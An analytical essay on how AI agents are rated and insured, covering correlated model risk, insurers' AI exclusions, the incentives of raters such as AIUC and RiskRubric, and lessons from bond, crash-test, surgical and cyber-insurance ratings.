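At $500,000 per claim, the expected cost is $10 million a year in all three portfolios. But 35 claims cost $17.5 million, while 1,000 claims cost $500 million. An insurer that collected $12 million a year in premiums would need more than 40 years of premiums to pay for a year with 1,000 claims. Scores for individual agents would be the same in all three portfolios, since every agent has a 2 percent risk.

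Structured finance had the same weakness before the 2008 financial crisis. Some claims on pools of loans would lose money only if many of the loans defaulted. In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Coval, Jurek and Stafford start with a pool of two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. A senior claim on the pool loses money only if both default. The chance of this is 1 percent if the defaults are independent and 10 percent if the bonds always default together, although each bond is equally risky in both cases.

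A companion paper, *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009), showed that securities with equal ratings could differ in their exposure to a common shock. A rating describes how likely a security is to default, but not whether it will default when others do. Some highly rated claims on loan pools would default almost only in a severe recession. Investors accepted roughly the same return on them as on ordinary bonds with the same rating, though they should have received a higher one because losses hurt more in a recession.

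Unlike those investors, AI insurers can ask which language model an agent uses, and then limit how many agents they cover on any one model. AIUC suggests that financial institutions and regulators track how many institutions rely on the same model, agent platform or data source, and how long it takes to contain and reverse an agent's mistakes. Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* mentions that the company is developing controls on accumulation as well as on pricing.

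Gallagher Re warns in a white paper that flaws in widely used AI models could cause losses across industries and countries at once (Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). An insurer can limit its losses from a hurricane by spreading its policies across regions, but spreading AI policies across countries doesn't help if the agents run on the same model. Existing methods for modelling catastrophes don't handle this shared risk well.

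A portfolio in which every agent runs on the same model is an extreme case. A flaw in the model won't harm every agent equally, since vendors add their own safeguards and some agents can't make payments at all. The model's developer may also be able to fix the flaw for everyone within hours, although an update can spread a new fault just as quickly.

Scores may make accumulation worse. If insurers give the biggest discounts to agents built on the highest-scoring model, more vendors will choose that model, and a hidden flaw in it will affect more policies. AIUC warns that relying on a few testing methods can also create "correlated false confidence". If one test misses a flaw, every insurer that used it will have accepted the same bad risk.

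Some people look to the government for help with the largest losses. Kvist cites US nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance but the law caps their liability (at about $15 billion, according to Kvist). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI losses too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover. Such a scheme would make ordinary cover easier to sell, but it would give insurers less reason to worry about how many of their customers use the same AI model.

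### AI exclusions in standard policies

Some insurers exclude AI risks rather than score them. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and offences such as defamation. One excludes all three when they arise from generative AI, while another excludes only defamation and similar offences.

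If the retailer's agent told a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products, the broader exclusion could leave the retailer to pay for the injury. The exclusion wouldn't change who pays for wrong refunds, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a company's own financial losses.

Individual insurers have also drafted their own exclusions. S&P Global, citing the *Financial Times*, noted in February 2026 that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims. W. R. Berkley's wording was especially broad and applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. A filed exclusion may therefore not appear in an insurer's current policies.

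An exclusion treats every AI system alike, so a vendor with an excellent score loses its cover along with a careless one. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should instead use existing AI governance frameworks to decide whom to cover. This is sensible advice for risks that differ between companies, but it doesn't address accumulation. A well-governed company can still depend on the same model as many others, and an insurer that already covers too many companies using that model may have good reason to exclude the next one.

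Exclusions also create demand for policies that explicitly cover AI, and several specialists expanded or entered this market in 2026. Armilla raised its limits, Mosaic introduced new cover, and Testudo, a start-up, began to offer AI insurance. Armilla and Chaucer have launched Vanguard AI, which coordinates cyber, technology and AI liability cover so that a gap between policies is less likely to leave a claim uncovered.

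Most policies that don't mention AI leave that problem unsolved. In Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, Armilla's technology chief, Baiju Devani, says the gap between what insurers intend to cover and what they actually cover is growing. Armilla, which has an interest in selling standalone AI cover, suggests that companies ask their brokers in writing whether their policy covers AI errors, whether it covers guarantees they have given to customers, and who decides whether AI caused a loss.

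## Who pays for the rating

Quarterly tests of an AI agent and yearly audits of its vendor are expensive, and the retailer that relies on the results may pay for none of them. Whoever does pay has some influence over the rater, even without asking for a better score.

### Four ways to fund a rater

Under an issuer-pays arrangement, such as AIUC-1's, the rated party pays. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the company building the agent pays a yearly fee, which depends on how much of the product there is to test. A rater paid this way can give its results to every buyer for free, but it may lose the rated company as a customer if it gives a harsh rating.

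A rater that charges buyers has more reason to look for faults, but it has trouble collecting the money because grades are easy to share. If one retailer pays for a test of Agent X, others may learn the result without paying, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Buyers also don't always want strict grades. A manager who has already chosen a product, and whose company requires a B, would be happy with a lenient rater.

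An insurer that pays for a test has its own money at risk. Once it has issued a policy, it benefits directly from any further reduction in risk, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. But that applies only to losses the policy covers. Even with this incentive, cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security controls, according to CSIS. Perhaps no insurer wanted to pay for thorough inspections that would drive customers to a less demanding competitor.

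A charity or public body can pay for ratings that no vendor would buy, such as an F in the AI Safety Index. The rater then depends on donors or politicians for money, and often on the rated companies for access.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Investors used to pay for bond ratings through subscriptions. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, so for about four years the agencies rated the same bonds under different arrangements. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise came from bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the strongest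 incentive to give a higher rating.

Far more money was at stake in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on the pool in slices. The larger the AAA slice, the more the CDO's creator could earn. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs and compared the AAA slice implied by a leading agency's model with the slice the agency approved. The agency often approved a larger slice, by an average of about 12 percent of the CDO's value. CDOs with the smallest AAA slices under the model tended to get the largest upward adjustments. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA.

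The CDOs with larger adjustments later had more severe downgrades, which is hard to explain if the analysts were using good judgment. But Griffin and Tang couldn't observe why the analysts made these adjustments, and analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model.

### How shopping inflates honest ratings

A published rating can be too high even if every rater is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that obtains several ratings and discloses only the best. Each rater's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but buyers see only the highest and take it at face value.

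The table shows how many points this adds to a score on average, if the raters' errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Typical error of one rater | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| 4 points | +2.3 | +3.4 | +4.7 |
| 8 points | +4.5 | +6.8 | +9.3 |

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, shopping for the most favorable rating is worthwhile for an issuer when the product is complex, because raters nearly agree on simple products and differ more on complex ones. More competition among raters makes the resulting bias worse, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from. Letting investors commission the ratings reduces the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for information could then collapse.

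AI agents are complex and their raters disagree a lot, so vendors have plenty to gain from shopping around for a favourable rating. A buyer can prevent some of this by naming the rater in the tender instead of accepting any recognised certificate.

Raters may also adapt to one another. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one. Shopping alone doesn't explain this, because a second AAA should then have been a good sign. The agencies made upward adjustments when their competitor had more lenient assumptions.

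### When competition and reputation help

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the expansion of Fitch, which charges issuers, as Moody's and S&P do. Fitch's share of corporate ratings grew from about a tenth in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately.

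Fitch may have expanded most in industries that were unusual in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for such differences and found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. They concluded that the agencies were protecting their reputations.

In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, Xia (2014) studied a different kind of competitor, Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors. Xia compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, apparently because investors could now compare them with Egan-Jones's.

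Earlier evidence also suggests that reputation restrains raters. If agencies delayed downgrades to please their best customers, bond prices should fall unusually far before those downgrades. Covitz and Harrison (2003), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*, checked about 2,000 rating changes and did not find this pattern.

Reputation probably works best when outsiders can catch mistakes. Corporate bonds have long default records, and there are thousands of issuers, so no single customer matters much to an agency. A handful of banks created many of the CDOs, and the defaults came after agencies had collected fees for years. AI ratings look more like CDO ratings because little published evidence compares them with losses. On this evidence, the retailer would gain more from a new rater that charges buyers than from another one competing for vendors'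 fees.

### ESG raters with other business to protect

Investors are the main customers of most large ESG raters, which should reduce the pressure to be lenient. But a rater's owner may sell something else to the rated companies. In 2019, Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P agreed to buy RobecoSAM's ESG ratings business. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) compared companies that already paid the new owners for credit ratings with companies that didn't.

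After the acquisitions, the paying clients' ESG ratings rose relative to those of the other companies. The increase was larger for clients that did more business with the owner, and the inflated ratings were less informative about later ESG news. Shared ownership may also matter. Tang, Yan and Yao (2021), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that raters gave higher scores to companies with which they had a large shareholder in common.

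The EU's regulation on ESG ratings (2024/3005), which has applied since 2 July 2026, deals with some of these ties. Raters generally need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority. The legal entity that issues the ratings can't also sell consulting, credit ratings or audits. It may offer certain other services, including insurance, if it keeps the work separate and takes steps to prevent conflicts of interest. Raters must also disclose their methods, data sources, ownership and the criteria they use to set fees.

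A separate legal entity is a modest safeguard, because both entities can belong to the same parent, and the bias Li, Lou and Zhang found came from the parent's other business. Disclosure at least lets an investor see the connection. The regulation doesn't cover AI risk ratings, but it is a useful standard for them.

### AIUC's combined roles

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step.

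Each vendor also chooses which accredited auditor to hire. Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older security report for service companies.

According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC also helps vendors fix gaps in their policies and safeguards, then tests the result. AIUC is therefore partly testing its own advice. An ESG rater in the EU would probably have to move this kind of work to a separate company. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, stresses that it acts only as an assessor, not a consultant. That makes the audit more independent, but AIUC still runs the technical tests.

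Kvist responds that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict. Moody's had no direct financial stake in the bonds it rated, whereas AIUC earns less if certified agents cause large losses. Kvist's favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded around 1900 to test electrical products.

Insurers pay the claims on the policies AIUC arranges, so AIUC's stake is smaller than some accounts suggest. Stan (2026) writes in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that the certifying body "also underwrites the risk". But Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would be a managing general agent, which arranges policies on behalf of insurers, and would not use its own balance sheet. If losses are large, he said, "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less".

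Mindgard describes AIUC's insurance income as a commission on premiums, possibly with another that depends on the insurer's results. Neither account gives a percentage, but in both, AIUC pays no part of a claim and can lose only its commission and future business. The arrangement isn't unique, since Armilla, which also assesses AI systems, is a managing general agent too, according to *Armilla AI* from Lloyd's.

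A hypothetical example shows how weak this incentive could be. A certifier charges a vendor $60,000 a year and receives 20 percent of the insurer's profit on the vendor's policy. A sound agent has a 2 percent annual chance of a $500,000 claim and a weak one has a 6 percent chance, so insuring the weak one costs $20,000 a year more on average. The certifier would bear at most $4,000 of that, but it would lose its $60,000 fee if it rejected the vendor. Even if the certifier paid every claim itself, it would expect to pay $30,000 a year for the weak agent, which is still less than the fee.

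AIUC's financial stake is weakest where buyers most need it. Its commission can't fall below zero, so AIUC would lose no more from a $10 million claim than from one just large enough to wipe out the commission. Vendors can also get certified without buying the insurance, in which case AIUC loses no commission if the system fails.

Kvist's stronger argument is that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. One disastrous claim could do this quickly, but a gradual decline in standards would be much harder to spot, because an insurer needs more than 1,000 policies in each group to reliably tell a 4 percent claim rate from a 2 percent one.

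Large buyers provide another check. Security leaders from companies such as JPMorgan Chase advise AIUC on the standard, and a lax standard would hurt those companies. But the rated side is involved too. Vendors of certified agents suggest safeguards for the standard, and Anthropic's deputy security chief advises on it. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is an AIUC investor, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. These ties are probably too loose to affect any one test, but buyers should know about them.

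Lawmakers also have to decide who should choose the tester. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises bills under which AI developers would typically select and pay the private organisations that certify them. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. Five verifiers would give a developer some scope to pick a lenient one. LawAI would instead require liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment.

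AIUC's founders have suggested something similar for the most advanced AI companies. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes that these companies put their own money into a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their mistakes. But the members might also prefer standards that are cheap for all of them to meet.

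Before it buys, the retailer can ask which insurer would pay a claim on Agent X, and whether that insurer chose the tester or only received the certificate.

### RiskRubric's partner firms

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, says RiskRubric's core ratings are free. Companies do the testing. The first version was a joint project with Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma (Cloud Security Alliance, *RiskRubric Overview*, 2025). The three testing partners for version 2 all sell AI security or assurance services.

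Tumeryk is the most closely involved of the three, because its chief executive, Rohit Valia, co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026). The company has also launched a trial version of an assessment service based on RiskRubric and markets the service to AI developers and vendors as well as buyers (Tarre).

A security company that rates AI products has reasons to score them too low or too high. A low score makes its other services look necessary, while a high one pleases a vendor that is already a customer. Valia's role in the method isn't improper in itself, because people who test AI systems for a living know what can be tested. But a testing company that helps design a score may weight it towards the failures its own tool is good at finding.

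Testers must keep raw results for audit and state which version of the method they used. They must also disclose when they score their own products or those of an affiliate, but the rule, as Catteddu describes it, doesn't cover customers' products. PointGuard would have to disclose that it made a product it scored, but apparently not that a vendor it scored pays it for security work. The ESG evidence suggests that customers matter at least as much as affiliates, and the Cloud Security Alliance could close the gap by adding "customers" to the rule.

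The confidence index offers some protection against shopping for scores. If a vendor got scores from all three testers and managed to publish only the best, the index would show that the score came from one tester. A buyer could then ask what the other two found.

### Evaluators that depend on donors

Charity-funded evaluators have no sales to lose, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many still have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and staff. It names, among others, AIUC's Dattani, who sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety.

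AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these rules, a company could not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's more detailed rules have gaps. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the check on employment misses pending job offers. Evaluators also know they may lose access next time if their report is critical, and disclosure rules can't fix that.

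These ties make bias possible but don't show that it has occurred. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 doesn't look like an attempt to please the company. Donor-funded raters can also be too harsh. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and low grades in its Index support that case.

### Disputing a score

A company that thinks its score is wrong needs a way to challenge it, particularly if it isn't the rater's customer. In June 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published the *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings*, which Bitsight and SecurityScorecard endorsed. Under these principles, any rated organisation can see its rating and the data behind changes in it, challenge the rating, and submit corrections, whether or not it pays the rater. The rater must have an appeals process, mark a rating as disputed until the two sides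 resolve the matter, and protect confidential information that the company provides during the dispute.

These rights work well for factual errors. An outside-in scan may wrongly link a retailer to an infected computer that belongs to another company, and ownership records can settle the matter. Disputes over AI tests often involve judgment. Agent Y resisted 156 of 200 attacks, and its vendor might argue that ten of the 44 failures revealed only shops' public addresses. If the rater agreed, Agent Y's total would rise from 81.8 to 82.8, above Agent X's 82.2.

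The vendor has to see the ten prompts and answers to argue its case. But it could then prepare for those prompts, so some testers keep them secret. An independent reviewer could examine them instead, and RiskRubric's rule on keeping raw results would make that possible. However, Catteddu's list of rules doesn't include a right of appeal.

The Chamber's principles are voluntary, and they leave the rater to run its own appeals process. The EU's rules for ESG ratings legally require raters to handle complaints and to let a company point out factual errors before they first publish its rating.

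Appeals can also bias scores upward, because vendors rarely complain about a score that is too high. Suppose scores are typically off by four points in either direction, and every vendor whose score is too low gets it corrected. The average score would then be 1.6 points too high. To offset this, a rater could recheck a random sample of the answers it passed whenever it reviews the ones it failed.

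## How scores change what vendors work on

A vendor that is unhappy with its score can appeal, but it can also work on whatever the rater measures. Scores are meant to encourage this work, up to a point. If a rater tests whether agents leak addresses and vendors fix the leaks, customers are safer. But a vendor has a limited number of engineers, and preparing an agent for the rater's prompts leaves them less time to work on how it handles a real shop's payment system.

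### Holmstrom and Milgrom's model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic account of this problem. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics prefer a fixed salary because they expect teachers paid by test scores to neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

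Suppose the teacher does two kinds of work and the tests measure only one of them. In the model, the best bonus for each unit of measured performance is

bonus = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The *C* terms describe how the teacher's costs rise with effort, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured work the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The denominator is larger if the test is noisy (*σ*²) and the teacher dislikes uncertain pay (*r*), so a noisier test justifies a smaller bonus.

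The table leaves out noise and assumes that a unit of measured work is worth $4 and a unit of unmeasured work $6.

| When measured work rises by one unit, unmeasured work | Best bonus per unit |
|---|---|
| Falls by one unit | −$2 |
| Falls by half a unit | $1 |
| Stays the same | $4 |
| Rises by half a unit | $7 |

A negative bonus would fine teachers for good results, and they could avoid it by letting their pupils fail. The best practical bonus in that case is therefore zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of work support each other, the bonus should be higher than the measured work alone would justify.

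Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a customer who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the work is done, and to whom a careless job is worthless. The best contract then has no bonus for finishing on time. The result is this extreme because the builder in the model finds an hour of either kind of work equally tiring, so even a tiny bonus shifts all the effort to speed. Real builders and safety engineers usually care somewhat about doing the job properly.

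In the model, an employer can also restrict what workers do instead of paying them a bonus to choose well, or give measured and unmeasured work to different people. An insurer could likewise require human approval of large refunds as a condition of cover. A vendor could give its unscored safety work a separate team and budget, so that efforts to improve its grade don't take staff away from that work.

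### Dividing ten units of effort

Suppose the vendor of Agent X has ten units of staff effort to divide between scored and unscored safety work. Scored work makes the agent better at resisting the kinds of prompts the rater uses, while unscored work includes checking what the agent does when the payment system fails halfway through a refund.

The vendor prevents $10,000 × √*s* of losses a year with *s* units of scored work and $20,000 × √*u* with *u* units of unscored work, so each extra unit of either kind prevents less than the last. The vendor bears all these losses itself, perhaps because they come from losing customers, which its insurance doesn't cover.

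If the score earns no reward, the vendor divides its effort so that the last bit of scored work prevents as much loss as the last bit of unscored work. It does two units of scored work and eight of unscored work, which together prevent $70,700 of losses.

Suppose the agent's score is 50 + 15√*s* and an insurer cuts the premium by $2,000 for every point above 50. Scored work then earns the vendor another $30,000 × √*s*, so the vendor switches to eight units of scored work and two of unscored. The switch raises the score from 71 to 92 and leaves the vendor $28,300 a year better off, but its work now prevents only $56,600 of losses.

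A discount a third as large would lead to an even split, a score of about 84, and $67,100 in prevented losses. The smaller discount does much less damage, but an insurer that looked only at scores would think the larger one was working better.

The result changes if the two kinds of work overlap or if the vendor had few safety staff to begin with.

| Situation | Scored and unscored units without discount | With discount | Losses prevented without discount | With discount |
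|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed staff, separate work | 2 and 8 | 8 and 2 | $70,700 | $56,600 |
| Fixed staff, half of scored work also counts as unscored | 6.7 and 3.3 | 10 and 0 | $77,500 | $76,300 |
| Staff grow from 2 units to 10 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 8 and 2 | $31,600 | $56,600 |

The discount does almost no harm when work done to improve the score also helps with other problems. For example, preparing for attack prompts might lead engineers to build better logs, which help them trace failed refunds.

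The discount clearly improves safety when the vendor would otherwise do very little. Even the unscored work increases slightly. Many young AI companies may be in this position, particularly when their customers bear most of the losses. An insurer could therefore get more from a discount that brings careless vendors up to a decent standard than from one that rewards good vendors for every further point.

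Published weights help a vendor decide where to start. Under the version 2 weights that Catteddu announced for RiskRubric, raising the total by one point takes five more points on security or 6.25 on any other pillar. A vendor that wants a higher total will therefore work on security unless a point there takes over 1.25 times as much work as a point elsewhere. This choice may have little to do with what threatens its customers. Secret weights would make it harder to choose work for its effect on the score, but honest vendors would have to guess what to fix.

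### Crash tests and the untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has used scores as an incentive for decades. In 2012 it introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with a quarter of its width. The impact largely bypasses the car's main front structure, so the passenger compartment takes most of the energy. At first, about 10 percent of vehicles got a good rating and 40 percent got a poor one. By 2023 nearly every vehicle tested earned a good rating, according to the IIHS article *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

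The test covered only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many have no passenger. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor.

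The 2015 Toyota RAV4 did worst. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door came open. Engineers could see that the RAV4's two sides differed once the bumper cover was off. But the Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides and still did much worse on the passenger's. An inspector who only examined the design would have missed the Forester's weakness, just as a rater who only reads a vendor's documents can miss a weakness in an AI system.

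These results don't show that the test made passengers less safe. IIHS had no passenger-side results for the same models from before 2012, so passenger protection may have stayed the same while driver protection improved. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side so that they could improve more models quickly. The evidence supports the multitask argument's weaker claim, that unmeasured quality may not improve along with measured quality, better than its stronger claim that unmeasured quality falls.

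Engineers also ran an older, wider-overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V. Both cars did about as well as on the driver's side. In countries where the driver sits on the right, other organisations already ran the wider test on that side, so manufacturers that sold a design worldwide had to protect both sides. No other organisation ran the small overlap test. AI vendors may likewise have less reason to tailor a product to one rater if buyers consult several that test different things.

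IIHS later added a passenger-side test, and from the 2018 model year a car needed a good or acceptable result in it to win the institute's top award (Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). Nearly all tested cars now get a good rating on both sides. Scoring the neglected area worked, but the new requirement came about six years after the first test.

### Whether better crash ratings mean fewer deaths

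Researchers have also checked whether people in cars with better crash ratings were less likely to die, and AI scores have no comparable record. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compares driver deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 across the four ratings, adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics.

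| Rating | Small overlap: lower risk of death in frontal crashes than "poor" | Side test: lower risk of death in left-side crashes than "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 12% | 70% |
| Acceptable | 11% | 64% |
| Marginal | 5% | 49% |

The small overlap figures probably understate the benefit in the crashes that the test imitates. Researchers can't identify those crashes in US crash databases, so Teoh and Monfort had to include every kind of frontal crash.

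The side-test figures come from an earlier analysis of vehicles with side airbags (IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011)). According to *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, the pattern was similar for deaths per crash and deaths per registered vehicle, which suggests that differences in crash rates don't explain it, as they might if safe cars attracted more careful drivers.

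In both tests, acceptable cars are nearly as safe as good ones. An insurer that gave a large discount for moving from acceptable to good would be paying for a small average improvement.

Vehicles in the top band also differ in ways that matter. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that ten centimetres less movement of the pillar between the front and rear doors into the cabin was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of death for the driver. For most of the test's measurements, at least three-quarters of the vehicles were already within the good range, yet the measurements still predicted deaths. A manufacturer whose vehicle already has a good rating gets no credit for improving these measurements further unless IIHS raises the standard.

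### Report cards for heart surgeons

Surgeons have some choice over which patients they operate on, unlike car manufacturers, who can't choose the barrier their cars hit in a crash test. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see about a patient.

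*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) reported that the state's risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. But *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) pointed out that hospitals had also begun to record far more illness in their patients, which lowers the adjusted rate even if the number of deaths stays the same. The share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease, for example, rose from 6.9 to 17.4 percent.

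In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) tested the effect of the report cards using Medicare records of elderly heart patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. Hospitals and patients were better matched, but costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

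Comparing states is better than tracking only New York's death rate, because surgery was improving everywhere. The comparison also includes patients who never had an operation, who don't appear in a surgeon's score.

AI vendors can choose easy cases for testing. A vendor might certify a simple agent that answers questions about opening hours, then use the certificate to sell one that issues refunds. It might also remove a useful but risky feature before a test and restore it afterwards.

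### Restaurant grades and environmental ratings

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores went up, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California. For years this was a popular example of a simple grade that made a product safer.

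Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-analysed the case with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that a salmonella outbreak had raised hospital admissions in Southern California before grading began, and that much of the apparent benefit came from the end of that outbreak. They found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

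The grades may still have made some kitchens cleaner, but the rise in inspection scores doesn't prove it, because an inspector who knows that 89 means a B may be reluctant to take another point from a restaurant at 90. AI raters who report that scores have gone up since launch have the same problem. They need a separate measure of harm, and a comparison group that didn't experience the same events.

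Environmental ratings are a more hopeful example. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) made use of the rating agency KLD's decision to cover more companies. They measured the toxic emissions of several hundred firms, which US plants have to report. Firms that received poor ratings later improved more than others. The effect came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and those with cheap improvements available.

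This fits the case of the vendor that would otherwise do little. A bad grade is most likely to help when the company has problems that are easy to fix and expects someone, such as a regulator, to care. Emissions were also a real outcome rather than KLD's opinion, although the companies calculated their own figures.

### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for discounts on AI cover, and the early evidence is disappointing. Woods and Moore (2020) reviewed it in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* and found little sign that insurers used premiums to reward particular safeguards. Insurers helped more clearly after a breach, by supplying lawyers and technical experts. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security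 Challenge* that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

Insurers became stricter after large ransomware losses around 2020. *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) describes how many began to require companies to install safeguards such as multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. The change came mainly through these minimum requirements rather than small discounts for better scores, which supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestion that restrictions can replace rewards.

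These studies rely mostly on interviews, policy documents and earlier research. They show what insurers asked for, but not how many breaches the new requirements prevented. Criminals were also changing their methods at the time, and seeing competitors hit by ransomware gave companies their own reasons to improve security. A fall in claims after 2020 would therefore not by itself show that insurance worked.

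### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

An AI vendor may be able to raise its safety score without doing any safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Safetywashing* by giving each of dozens of language models a single score for general ability, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checking how closely it correlated with scores on safety benchmarks.

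The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for some benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. A developer could do well on both by building a more capable model for purely commercial reasons. Other benchmarks had little or negative correlation with capability. For example, more capable models did worse on WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, where less knowledge is scored as safer.

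The models tested in the 2024 study are long out of date, but the method is still useful because a rater with scores for current models can repeat it in an afternoon. The Systemic Risk Index has a separate slider for capability, which lets users consider capability and risk together.

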